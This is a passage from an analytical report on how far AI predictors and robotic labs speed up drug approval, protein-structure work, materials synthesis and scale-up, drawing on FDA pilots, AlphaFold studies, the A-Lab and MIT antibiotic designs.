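The last row is far too generous because that stage also includes work such as making the drug and refining the molecule. The others probably are as well. A company usually needs only a short animal study to start Phase I and can run the longer ones while the first patients take the drug, so cutting a six-month study to three months may save no calendar time. Ending animal studies altogether would probably save between a few months and a year, but it would not shorten the human trials.

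Some companies might save more, because a company that has to wait for primates loses time before its study starts. The FDA says a primate can cost up to $50,000, which suggests that the animals are scarce. At that price, the 144 primates in a typical antibody programme cost $7.2 million, about 1% of the $650–750 million that the FDA gives as the cost of developing an antibody.

Other changes to the early steps could save as much time without replacing any tests. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot programme for companies preparing their first human trial. Each company works with a research institution that advises on its application, and FDA staff review each part of the application as it arrives. According to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*, the agency has suggested that clearer early requirements could save 6 to 12 months. The formal review takes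 only 30 days, so nearly all of that saving would have to come from shorter preparation.

The FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions for its small expedited IND pilot by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. The pilot doesn't change the standards for starting a trial, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*. Australia goes further by letting companies give the first dose within five or six weeks, without the regulator reviewing their data beforehand.

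On 30 September another US agency, ARPA-H, which funds high-risk health research, launched the SURPASS programme to redesign clinical trials. Winning teams will get five years of funding to merge trial phases, analyse results as they come in, and automate the running of trials. Some will use simulated patients to plan a trial or to reduce the size of its control group. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) quotes the programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, as seeing "no reason why we cannot cut timeline in half or more". That is a goal, and she also said the savings were hard to quantify.

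In April 2026 the FDA announced that two cancer trials, one run by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, were under way to test whether it could follow results in real time. It had validated the data sharing only for AstraZeneca's trial, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*. Companies normally collect the data, analyse them and submit them in batches, which can delay a regulator's decision by years. Following results in real time could shorten the gaps between phases, where drugs spend well over a year.

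### Slow regulators or immature methods

Before the roadmap came out, animal-welfare campaigners Amundson and Block (2025) petitioned the FDA to state in its regulations, as well as its guidance, that companies don't have to test on animals. They welcome the roadmap for including the reforms they wanted. A company that is unsure what reviewers will accept has good reason to run the animal study anyway, since a rejected application would cost it more than the study. According to a BioSpace opinion article, *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, the Senate has passed a further bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, to write the changes into regulation.

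The FDA has reduced that uncertainty with a searchable list of cases in which it accepts shorter studies or other methods, but it has been slow to qualify new methods. It had accepted a liver chip into its qualification programme by April 2025, and a year later a liver chip, probably the same one, was still in the final stages.

People who doubt the methods can point to their history. Altasciences, which has an interest in the matter because it runs drug studies for other companies, notes that announcements of this kind go back to 2004 and that government agencies formed a consortium to develop the methods in 2008. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects new methods to require time and FDA staff. The FDA says it has no validated replacement for studies of long-term toxicity or harm to a fetus.

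Supporters and opponents of replacing animal tests both cite evidence that proves less than it seems to. For example, the FDA often repeats that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. Most of those drugs fail because they don't help patients, which toxicity studies aren't meant to predict. The figure also excludes drugs dropped because they were toxic to animals, so it can't show how often animal tests prevent harm.

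The antibody TGN1412 is a better argument against relying on animals. Monkeys tolerated doses up to 500 times higher than the one planned for people, because the drug's target works differently in monkeys. All six healthy volunteers who received it in 2006 had a life-threatening immune reaction. Scientists then developed tests on human blood and immune cells, which the FDA says can identify any antibody that might cause such a reaction. However, one of the papers the FDA cites is subtitled "Whole blood cytokine release assays are poorly predictive for TGN1412 cytokine storm", so at least one version of these tests would have given poor warning of the 2006 reactions.

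### Data that would persuade a regulator

Under the FDA's standard, a new method must protect patients at least as well as the animal test it replaces. Officials want four kinds of evidence: how well the method would have predicted past cases of harm, how it compares with animal tests on the same new drugs, whether several laboratories get the same answer from it, and whether its predictions match what later happens to patients.

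In a validation study, one liver chip identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. Patients had taken those drugs only because animal studies hadn't ruled them out, so the result is good evidence for using the chip alongside animal tests to detect harms they miss. To replace animal tests, the chip would also have to detect the harms they catch, which is hard to check because few people have ever taken drugs that failed in animals. Cancer drugs might fill some of this gap, because doctors often give them to patients even when they were toxic in animals.

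The number of known harmful drugs also limits what a validation study can show. If a method misses a share m of harmful drugs, its chance of catching all of n such drugs is

(1 − m)^n

To be 95% sure that a method misses fewer than 5% of harmful drugs, scientists must test it on 59 harmful drugs without a single miss, because a method that missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 harmful drugs, again without a miss. Showing that a method is better than animal tests is easier. If the method catches 80% of harmful drugs and animal tests catch 60%, testing about 85 harmful drugs both ways would usually reveal the difference.

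The FDA has also suggested a randomised experiment, in which some new drugs would get three months of animal testing and others six, with or without AI predictions. This would avoid the bias in past data, but harms that appear only after the third month may be rare, so the experiment might need hundreds of drugs.

Liver injury is a promising place to start because many drugs have been stopped in development or withdrawn from sale for causing it, which gives scientists many examples to test a method on. They know of far fewer drugs that cause birth defects in people, partly because companies rarely test drugs during pregnancy. Animal tests for birth defects will probably be among the last to be replaced.

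## Whether predictors save time in the laboratory

Scientists mostly use narrow predictors years before a drug reaches a regulator, when they are still deciding which experiment to run next. AlphaFold offers the best chance to measure what laboratories gain from these predictors. DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021. Structural biologists must deposit the structures they solve by experiment in the Protein Data Bank if they want to publish them, so economists can count the structures laboratories solved before and after that date.

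### What AlphaFold changed

Google DeepMind says that the AlphaFold database may already have saved hundreds of millions of years of research time. That is roughly the number of predicted structures multiplied by a year or so of laboratory work for each. But scientists had solved only about 130,000 different protein structures in five decades and were not going to solve the other 200 million. The real saving depends on what laboratories would have done without the predictions.

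David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson (2025), of the Innovation Growth Lab, tried to estimate this in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*. They counted scientists as adopters once they had published work that built on AlphaFold, as shown by its citations. They then matched adopters with structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

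| Output of adopters, relative to similar non-adopters | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations in clinical articles | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Researchers who adopted AlphaFold solved many more structures than those who didn't, but published only slightly more papers. Even that small gain may not be due to AlphaFold, because the two groups may already have been diverging before its release. A paper that built on AlphaFold was about twice as likely as others to receive a clinical citation, but the people and laboratories that adopted it didn't receive more clinical citations overall.

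Laboratories that were about to solve many structures had more reason to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the 45% increase may reflect which laboratories adopted it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson point out that scientists who adopted other new methods of the period showed little or no such increase, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

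Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted deposits of experimental structures up to early 2024 and found almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before it. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures as often as before.

A 45% gain for adopters and a flat total are easier to reconcile than they look. According to Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold. If adopters made that fifth of all structures, and would have made 45% fewer-per-head without the tool in the sense that 1.45 shrinks back to 1, the whole field gained only

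1 ÷ (0.795 + 0.205/1.45) − 1 ≈ 7%

A gain that small could easily hide in the year-to-year wobble of the total.

### Why the experiments continued

Hill and Stein found that researchers had come to use AlphaFold when determining protein structures by experiment. About three-quarters of the structures in their sample came from X-raying crystals of the protein. The detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not where each wave is in its cycle, and researchers need both to calculate the structure. Most estimate the missing information by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess.

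Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement worked only if somebody had already solved the structure of a similar protein. Now a prediction can serve as the first guess. By early 2024, researchers using molecular replacement started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time when the protein had no solved relative, and about 10% of the time when it had one.

That removes an obstacle near the end of a long process. The team must still copy the gene, get cells to make the protein, purify it and grow the crystal, and these steps often fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites a US programme that solved protein structures on an industrial scale from 2000 to 2017. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected led to a deposited structure, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

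Hill and Stein report a median of 11 months between collecting the X-ray or microscope data and depositing the structure. If AlphaFold saves any time, it should shorten this interval, so comparing the interval for similar proteins before and after 2021 would test for time savings more directly than counting structures.

Experiments also give scientists information that AlphaFold doesn't. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but drug designers want the shape the protein takes when bound to a particular molecule. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Mohnen and Gans found that structures showing proteins in alternative shapes, or bound to other molecules, became more common after AlphaFold's release.

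Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led them to study unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. For a protein that AlphaFold predicts confidently throughout, deposits of structures rose by 41% and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. Sun and colleagues found that the share of structures that were new to the archive had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after 2021, mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

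The conflict is partly about wording, because the end of a decline is not the same as a rise. The two teams also define a new structure differently. But they give opposite answers about where confident predictions draw people, and neither paper settles the question. Neither team found that prediction had replaced experiments.

The gains are clearer among biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research papers on the first group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the second, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024.

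One such project concerned how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer. The prediction saved the team a search, but they still had to run the experiments that supported the idea.

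Hill and Stein saw no matching rise in published tests of whether possible drug molecules bind to these proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimates are noisy, and companies keep much of this work private. Still, a structure alone doesn't show that a protein matters in a disease, so it gives chemists little reason to start testing molecules against it.

### Hit rates of designed proteins

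Other predictors design proteins that don't exist in nature. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of designs that work when a laboratory makes and tests them. Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in 2025 that it had tested its antibody-design software, Chai-2, on 52 target proteins, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. The hit rate for earlier software was about 0.1%. The increase cuts the number of antibodies a laboratory has to make to expect one that binds from around a thousand to about six.

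If every design had a 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would give at least one binder 97% of the time (1 − 0.84²⁰), but they did so only half the time. The software therefore probably works much better on some targets than others, and a team with a difficult target can't count on getting a binder by ordering another 20 designs.

These numbers make older laboratory screening look much slower than it is, because screening tests candidates together rather than one at a time. In phage display, scientists attach a billion or more different antibodies to viruses, pour the mixture over the target and keep what sticks, all within weeks. Chai went from design to test in under two weeks, which saves some time at the start of a programme. Its approach may also let designers aim at a chosen spot on the target, but a binder still needs much more work before it becomes a drug.

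### How a self-driving laboratory works

If software can propose good designs in minutes, the obvious next move is to speed up the testing. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them. A typical system works in a loop:

1. People set the goal and the limits, such as which ingredients the robot may use and how much of each.
2. The software picks a first batch of experiments spread across the possibilities.
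3. Robots weigh, mix, heat and move the samples, and instruments measure the result.
4. The software fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For every untried recipe, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how unsure that prediction is.
5. The software picks the next batch, mixing recipes that look good with recipes it knows little about, and the loop starts again.

A well-known example is a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for mixtures that make hydrogen from water under light. It could vary ten ingredients and ran 688 experiments in eight days. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected this and other reported speed-ups. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a water-testing robot at a Chinese energy institute.

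| System | Result | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen robot, 16 samples at a time | 688 experiments in 8 days | Half a day per experiment by hand | About 40 |
| Robot that picks bacterial colonies | 2,000 colonies an hour | Picking by hand | Over 20 |
| Water-testing robot | 40–45 tests a day | 12–15 a day for one person | About 3 |
| Robotic synthesis of nerve-targeting compounds | 20 compounds in 72 hours | 120 hours by hand | 1.7 |
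| Protein engineering with AI and automated tests | 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–2 |

### More experiments, at the same speed

The hydrogen robot's fortyfold gain comes apart neatly. It ran 43 batches of 16 in 192 hours, or one batch every four and a half hours. Half of an eight-hour working day is four hours. A batch therefore took slightly longer than a single experiment takes by hand. The robot gained a factor of 16 by running samples side by side and a factor of 3 by working nights, then lost about a tenth by being slower:

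16 × 3 × (4 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 43

Nothing in that calculation shortens the time between starting an experiment and getting its result. If the batches overlapped, each took longer than four and a half hours.

The speed-up depends just as much on the baseline. A chemist with a 16-place rack could also run samples side by side, and would then be slower than the robot only because she has to sleep. Liu and colleagues say that chemists rarely get through more than about ten organic reactions a day. The hydrogen robot did 86 experiments a day, which is about nine times that rate rather than 40, although the two kinds of chemistry differ.

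The water-testing robot is an even clearer example, since it moves at about human speed. Each test takes a person 25 to 30 minutes. At that pace, 40 to 45 tests take 17 to 22 hours, so the robot completes more tests mainly because it runs for more hours a day. Testing a single water sample would take just as long.

### What sets the floor

Many of these loops include steps that can't be shortened, which limits how fast they can run. Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, according to Liu and colleagues, but the yeast still needed time to grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed biomedical researchers, one of whom had run a project that measured an effect three months after treatment.

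Supplies are a less fundamental limit, but in practice they may take up more time. The protein-engineering project in the table took six months, including shipping delays. Its scientists thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and that a laboratory running continuously could do the work in one or two weeks. On those estimates, most of the six months did not depend on how fast proteins fold or robots move.

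Robots also have to work reliably. One water test described by Liu and colleagues involves 34 operations, such as opening a cap or pressing a button, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. A robot that got each operation right 99% of the time would complete only 71% of its tests without an error (0.99³⁴). At 99.9%, it would complete 97%. When something jams overnight, the remaining tests are delayed until a person comes in to fix it, and Hebenstreit and colleagues note that faults are harder to trace from a distance.

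Then there is the time to build the system and program it for the task. A robot beats manual work only if a project needs more than

setup time ÷ (manual time per experiment − robot time per experiment)

If setup takes 90 days and the speeds match those of the hydrogen project, about half a day per experiment by hand and 0.012 days by robot, the robot saves time overall only after about 184 experiments. A team that needs 50 would finish by hand in 25 days, before the robot had started. This is why exploratory research, where the plan changes every few weeks, is hard to automate.

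### When parallel runs can stand in for speed

Defenders of automation reasonably reply that running many experiments at once can replace several successive rounds. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a certain cell, there are 256 possible doses, and each test takes a week. If she tests one dose at a time, she can halve the remaining range every week. With more dishes, she can test several doses at once and narrow the range faster.

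| Doses tested each week | Weeks needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 255 | 1 | 255 |

With a robot that can handle 255 dishes, the researcher gets the answer in one week instead of eight. This takes 32 times as many tests, and the wait can never be shorter than one week.

This works because she could list all the possible answers beforehand. It fails when there are too many to test. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 variants with one amino acid changed, which a robot could test in one go, but about 1.8 million with two changes and over a billion with three. No laboratory tests a billion proteins one by one, so scientists improve a protein in rounds, starting each round from the best variant of the last. A predictor can save time by cutting the number of rounds. Parallel runs also can't help when scientists must see one result before they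 know what to ask next, as with Pauli's sperm proteins.

A better assay directly shortens the wait for each result. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials platform that cut the baking time for a sample from between two and six hours to ten minutes. Biologists can sometimes measure a quick signal, such as a protein that glows when a gene switches on, instead of waiting weeks for growth that would give them the same information. As with a surrogate endpoint, researchers first have to check the quick signal against the slow result.

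### A trial of whole projects

The speed-up of a single step is weak evidence of how much faster a whole project will be. One company that rents out remote-controlled laboratories claims to produce data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but by its own figures the time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one. Hebenstreit and colleagues also mention a PhD student who used a robotic platform to repeat years of earlier work in a week. But the student already knew which experiments had worked, and finding that out was presumably why the earlier work took years.

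A funder could test whether predictors shorten whole projects by randomly assigning teams to three groups. Each team would propose a project with a clear endpoint, such as making an enzyme tolerate temperatures ten degrees higher. One group would get the usual equipment, the second would also get good predictors, and the third would get predictors and time in an automated laboratory. The funder would measure the time from when a team received its project until an outside laboratory confirmed the result, including setup, shipping, breakdowns and dead ends. It would also count abandoned projects.

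The number of projects needed depends on how much their lengths vary. If the typical spread is a factor of about 1.8 either way (a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm of the duration), the rule of thumb for trial sizes gives about 12 projects per group to detect a halving of the time, and about 70 to detect a reduction of a quarter. The projects should be short, because the tools being tested would be outdated by the end of long ones. Researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues said their projects had taken six years on average. Protein engineering projects, which take 6 to 12 months, would be suitable.

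The funder should also include some projects that need animals and report them separately. If the enzyme projects finished much sooner and the animal projects didn't, biology would be the likely reason for the difference. If neither kind finished sooner, the funder would do better to look at ordering, staffing and planning before buying more robots.

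## Whether predicted materials and molecules can be made at scale

Many predicted materials and molecules never get as far as scale-up, because chemists can't make even a few milligrams of them.

The best-known list of predicted materials comes from GNoME, a narrow AI model from DeepMind that estimates how stable a crystal would be. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) reports that GNoME's developers started with about 48,000 stable crystals and found 2.2 million more structures that looked more stable than any known competing material. About 380,000 still looked stable when compared with one another, and Google DeepMind (2023) offered those to a public database. Other laboratories had already made 736 of GNoME's structures.

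Laboratories have made 736 of GNoME's candidates, or about one in 500. This isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The laboratories worked independently of GNoME, so their results are a check on its predictions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises a separate objection from the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once.

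### Why a stable crystal may not form

A computer judges whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with that of other compounds the same atoms could form. If the crystal has an energy of −500 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt) and the lowest-energy mixture of those compounds has −480, the crystal is judged stable by a margin of 20. If someone then adds a compound to the database that lowers the mixture's energy to −510, the same crystal is judged unstable. The result therefore depends on how complete the database is and how accurate its energies are.

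In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested such stability predictions at the University of Florida. They tried to make 34 compounds that public databases other than GNoME's own list gave as stable or nearly stable, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

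| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted compound, or another ordered form of it | 8 |
| A version of it with some elements mixed at random | 10 |
| A different random mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify | 4 |

Of the eight successes, chemists had already reported three, and two more closely resembled earlier finds, leaving three that were new by the strictest standard.

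The random mixtures have a simple cause. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where each element keeps to its own places in the crystal, but heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of places at random in equal numbers, the disorder lowers the free energy (which decides what forms at a given temperature) at 1,000 °C by

k × T × ln 2 = 0.0862 meV/K × 1,273 K × 0.693 ≈ 76 meV per mixed atom

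One target contained hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. Half of its atoms could mix among the same sites, so disorder could lower its free energy by up to 38 meV per atom, while one database had given the ordered crystal a stability margin of only 12 meV per atom. The team kept a sample at 1,000 °C for a week, and the molybdenum and iridium were still mixed. A disordered crystal can also behave differently from the ordered one, so it may lack the useful property that was predicted.

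Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for signs they could have checked beforehand that a compound would fail. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted chance of disorder, a margin below zero in one of the databases, and a structure that vibrations didn't make unstable in a simulation. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. If this pattern held for new compounds, a chemist would need about one and a half attempts for each success instead of four. But the team found the rule in results it already had, and such rules usually do worse on new cases.

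Success in making predicted compounds also depends on their chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in one well-understood family, and another that tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides but made none.

### Finding a recipe

A chemist who knows that a compound can exist must still choose the starting powders, temperature and heating time to make it. The chemist Gerbrand Ceder told Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that a synthesis sometimes works within two weeks and sometimes still hasn't worked after six months.

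Ceder helped run the best-known attempt to automate this search, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a self-driving laboratory for powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) describes 17 days in which the lab tried to make 58 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. The paper first reported 41 successes. After other chemists argued that none of the compounds was new to science, an *Author Correction* cut the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that "novel" had meant new to the lab's software.

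For each compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of powders, and a second model suggested a temperature. The A-Lab's robots weighed, mixed and baked the powders, then took an X-ray pattern of the result. If less than half of the sample was the target compound, another program used the failures to propose a better recipe. Recipes based on published ones produced 30 of the 36 successes. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about ten for each compound it made, and only 30% of them worked.

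Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. In a solid, atoms have to creep from one grain of powder into the next, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance:

reaction time ∝ (grain size)² ÷ diffusion rate

Grinding the grains to a third of their size cuts the time about ninefold, and heating helps by raising the diffusion rate. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and baked them at higher temperatures, two more compounds formed. Among the other failures, one starting powder evaporated, one product melted into a glass, and three targets probably looked stable only because of errors in the calculations.

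Furnace time limits the pace even when the recipe is right. The A-Lab heated each batch slowly to 300 °C, which took over two hours, then faster to its top temperature, where it stayed for four hours. A 1,000 °C recipe took about seven hours before cooling started, while the X-ray scan of a sample took eight minutes. To get through more recipes, the lab baked up to eight samples in each of four furnaces. Nobody would want most of GNoME's 380,000 crystals, but making them all at the A-Lab's rate of about two successes a day would take nearly 500 years.

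The short baking time also left a lot of by-product in many samples. Szymanski and colleagues say that longer heating with regrinding could give purer samples. Identifying the product can be difficult too. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically, so in two of the Florida samples the team couldn't tell whether the two metals were arranged as predicted.

### From a crucible to a factory

Two of the three new Florida compounds are about 90% platinum by weight. They might interest physicists, but they are unlikely to be manufactured at scale for products such as batteries. The A-Lab's researchers excluded platinum and other very rare elements from the start, along with radioactive and toxic ones.

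A useful material has to meet many such requirements at once. Suppose an insulator for computer chips must meet five, such as carrying heat well and surviving the rest of the manufacturing process, and one stable crystal in ten meets each. If the requirements are independent, one crystal in 100,000 meets all five, so a list of 380,000 would contain about four. This is a fair argument for long lists if somebody can measure all five properties cheaply.

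Engineers usually build a pilot plant before a full factory, because reactions behave differently in bulk. A vessel ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the surface for gaining or losing heat. Powder in the middle may stay too cool to react while powder at the edge overheats. Yield, the share of the raw material that ends up as product, also matters far more at scale, since a company may accept wasting half of a cheap powder in the laboratory but not half of a thousand tonnes.

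Making a material at scale can take a long time even when the material is already known. Graphite, which forms the negative electrode of most lithium-ion batteries, is an example. Molten Industries, a California company, splits natural gas into graphite and hydrogen, a reaction first patented in 1889. According to its chief executive, in NS Energy's *Molten Industries starts battery-grade graphite plant in Oakland*, nobody had worked out how to get high-quality graphite from the reaction.

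Molten opened a demonstration plant in November 2026. Chemical Processing's *Molten Commissions Methane Pyrolysis Plant for Battery-Grade Graphite* reports a capacity of 300 tonnes a year from a single reactor and a yield above 95%. In 2024 the company had outlined a plant with about 20 reactors making 15,000 tonnes a year, so each reactor would have to make about 750 tonnes, two and a half times as much as the first.

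Molten planned to offer samples to possible buyers from 1 December but had not named the buyers or a site for its next plant. Battery makers test a new electrode in their own cells, charging and discharging them until they wear out. If a buyer wants 1,000 cycles and each takes four hours, the test lasts 167 days, even if the buyer tests many cells at once. A new supplier also has to compete with China's established supply chain, which the International Energy Agency estimates supplied 94% of battery-grade graphite in 2025 and expects to supply about 91% in 2035.

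The US Department of Energy says that going from discovery to market usually takes "many years to decades", and hopes AI could cut this to months or a few years. Lithium cobalt oxide, the positive electrode of the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, is one of the quicker successes. John Goodenough's group in Oxford reported it in 1980, and Sony began selling the batteries in 1991.

Few if any AI-discovered materials appear to be in commercial use, or even in pilot production, as of December 2026. Blasting News' *L'IA di Discovered Materials scopre materiali innovativi per raffreddare i chip* (2026) reported in August that promising examples existed but nobody was selling them at scale. A manufacturer might be using one without announcing it. The closest example of scale-up is a robotic system called Rainbow, which ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals and, according to *Embodied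 AI for Scientific Discovery*, increased the size of the synthesis thirtyfold. Going from a gram to a tonne would take about four thirtyfold increases.

This is weak evidence that the predictors don't help, because GNoME's list came out only in 2023. A material from it that took as long to reach the market as lithium cobalt oxide did would arrive in about 2034.

### Antibiotics that chemists couldn't make

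Molecule generators have a similar problem. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used AI at MIT to design molecules against the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea and against *Staphylococcus aureus*, whose drug-resistant form is MRSA. They tried both growing molecules from a fragment that seemed to kill the bacteria and letting the software start from nothing.

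| | Gonorrhoea, from a fragment | *S. aureus*, from a simplified fragment | *S. aureus*, from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules generated | 7.5 million | 18.3 million | 29 million |
| Left after computer filters | 963 | 9,684 | 4,831 |
| Shortlisted for synthesis | 80 | Not stated | 90 |
| Made | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| Stopped the bacteria | 1 | 1, weakly | 6 |

Chemists tried to synthesise 27 of the 80 gonorrhoea molecules described in MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* and succeeded with two, a rate of 7%. The article reports that only two of the 80 could be synthesised, but nobody knows how many of the other 53 the chemists could have made. The 27 had already passed software filters for ease of synthesis, so the filters evidently let through many molecules that the chemists could not make.

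The team couldn't simply design molecules that were easier to make, because the feature that made its molecules hard to make also made them kill bacteria. Its first designs for *S. aureus* used a promising fragment with an unusual ring. A medicinal chemist picked the best five, and none could be made in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost. The researchers then simplified the fragment and made 16 molecules from it, but only one had any effect, at the highest dose tested. They also bought 12 molecules that contained the original fragment, and six of those worked.

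The last column looks much better, with 22 molecules from a shortlist of 90. Chemists had inspected those candidates by hand and kept the ones that looked possible to make. The software had also been free to choose any starting point, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from their judgement.

The best molecule from each of the two successful searches reduced infections in mice. According to The Annapurna Express' *AI designs antibiotics for gonorrhoea and MRSA superbugs*, which summarises a BBC report, both molecules need one or two years of refinement before human trials.

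### From milligrams to tonnes of a drug

The route that first gives chemists a few milligrams of a molecule is rarely the one that a factory uses. Process chemists redesign it to use fewer steps, cheaper ingredients and safer conditions. The number of steps matters because losses multiply. A ten-step route that keeps 80% of the material at each step has an overall yield of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

while a six-step route that keeps 90% at each step ends with 53%, about five times as much drug from the same starting material.

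If 160 patients take 100 mg of a drug every day for a year, the trial uses about 6 kg, not counting losses or spares. Treating 100,000 patients at the same dose takes more than 3.6 tonnes a year.

The company has to describe all of this in the manufacturing part of its application, called chemistry, manufacturing and controls, which covers the route, the suppliers, the tests on each batch and the impurities. International guidelines ask companies to identify any impurity above about 0.1% of a typical drug. The A-Lab counted a sample as a success when more than half of it was the target. The MIT chemists aimed for 95% purity, which is ample for a test in a dish but far too low for a medicine.

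The guidelines also call for at least 12 months of data on how three batches hold up in storage. Software can't shorten that year, but a company can store the batches during its Phase III trial, so the wait need not delay approval. The wait does cause a delay if the company changes its process late and has to show that the new product matches the one it tested on patients. Better route prediction would help most by getting the factory route right early.

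### What the tools have saved

RoboChem, a robot that tunes the conditions of chemical reactions, can optimise the synthesis of 10 to 20 molecules in a week, according to *Materials Informatics* (2026). The same task takes a student several months. This suggests the robot is at least ten times faster than one person working by hand at this step, which doesn't include moving production to a factory.

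For solids, Kristin Persson and her colleagues at Berkeley have built a model that predicts what a mixture of powders will turn into as it heats up, including temporary compounds and impurities. Earlier models considered only which compounds were most stable. This one also estimates how fast the atoms move, and slow movement was why most of the A-Lab's failed targets could not be made. Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials* reports that finding a recipe by trial and error can take weeks to years. The model takes minutes, but Market Business News' *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* notes that the team checked it on one family, compounds of barium, titanium and oxygen, against four published experiments. A user also has to propose the ingredients and the heating schedule, and nobody has yet reported how many furnace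 runs the model saves.

In one test, language models did badly at finding materials that can be made. Discovered Materials, a startup looking for chip insulators, asked seven models to find new ones by calculation. On its *Material Discovery Bench*, the models averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 discoveries per run, but only one material in the whole exercise had a plausible synthesis route.

A model that predicts whether a material can be made at scale would need records of factory runs, including the bad ones. According to *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum post, manufacturers such as TSMC, 3M and DuPont almost certainly keep the best materials data private. A public archive like the one used to train AlphaFold is unlikely to appear while those records are worth money.

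### How to tell whether the lag is shrinking

The cheapest test is to repeat the Florida experiment with the rule fixed in advance. Researchers would publish a list of predicted compounds that nobody has tried to make, half of which pass the three checks, then try to make them all and report every result. If half of the compounds that pass can form, compared with a quarter of the others, testing about 58 of each would usually be enough to show the difference. Arc melting takes minutes per sample, so a small group could finish in months. Repeating the test every two years would show whether predictions were getting easier to turn into crystals.

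Researchers would learn more about products by recording when a laboratory first made each new material, when a pilot plant first made it and when a customer first bought it, then comparing materials that AI proposed with others of the same kind. The time from laboratory to pilot plant would be informative within a few years. The record should include materials that companies abandoned, because counting only the successes would make the process look faster than it is.

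For drugs, the useful figures are the share of shortlisted AI designs that chemists manage to make within a fixed budget and the number of months from choosing a molecule to making the first kilogram. Contract manufacturers have these times for hundreds of molecules and could publish averages without naming their clients. If the share rose but the time didn't fall, the AI models would be proposing molecules that are easier to make, but factories would be no quicker at producing them.

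## Whether scientists can check and use what the models produce

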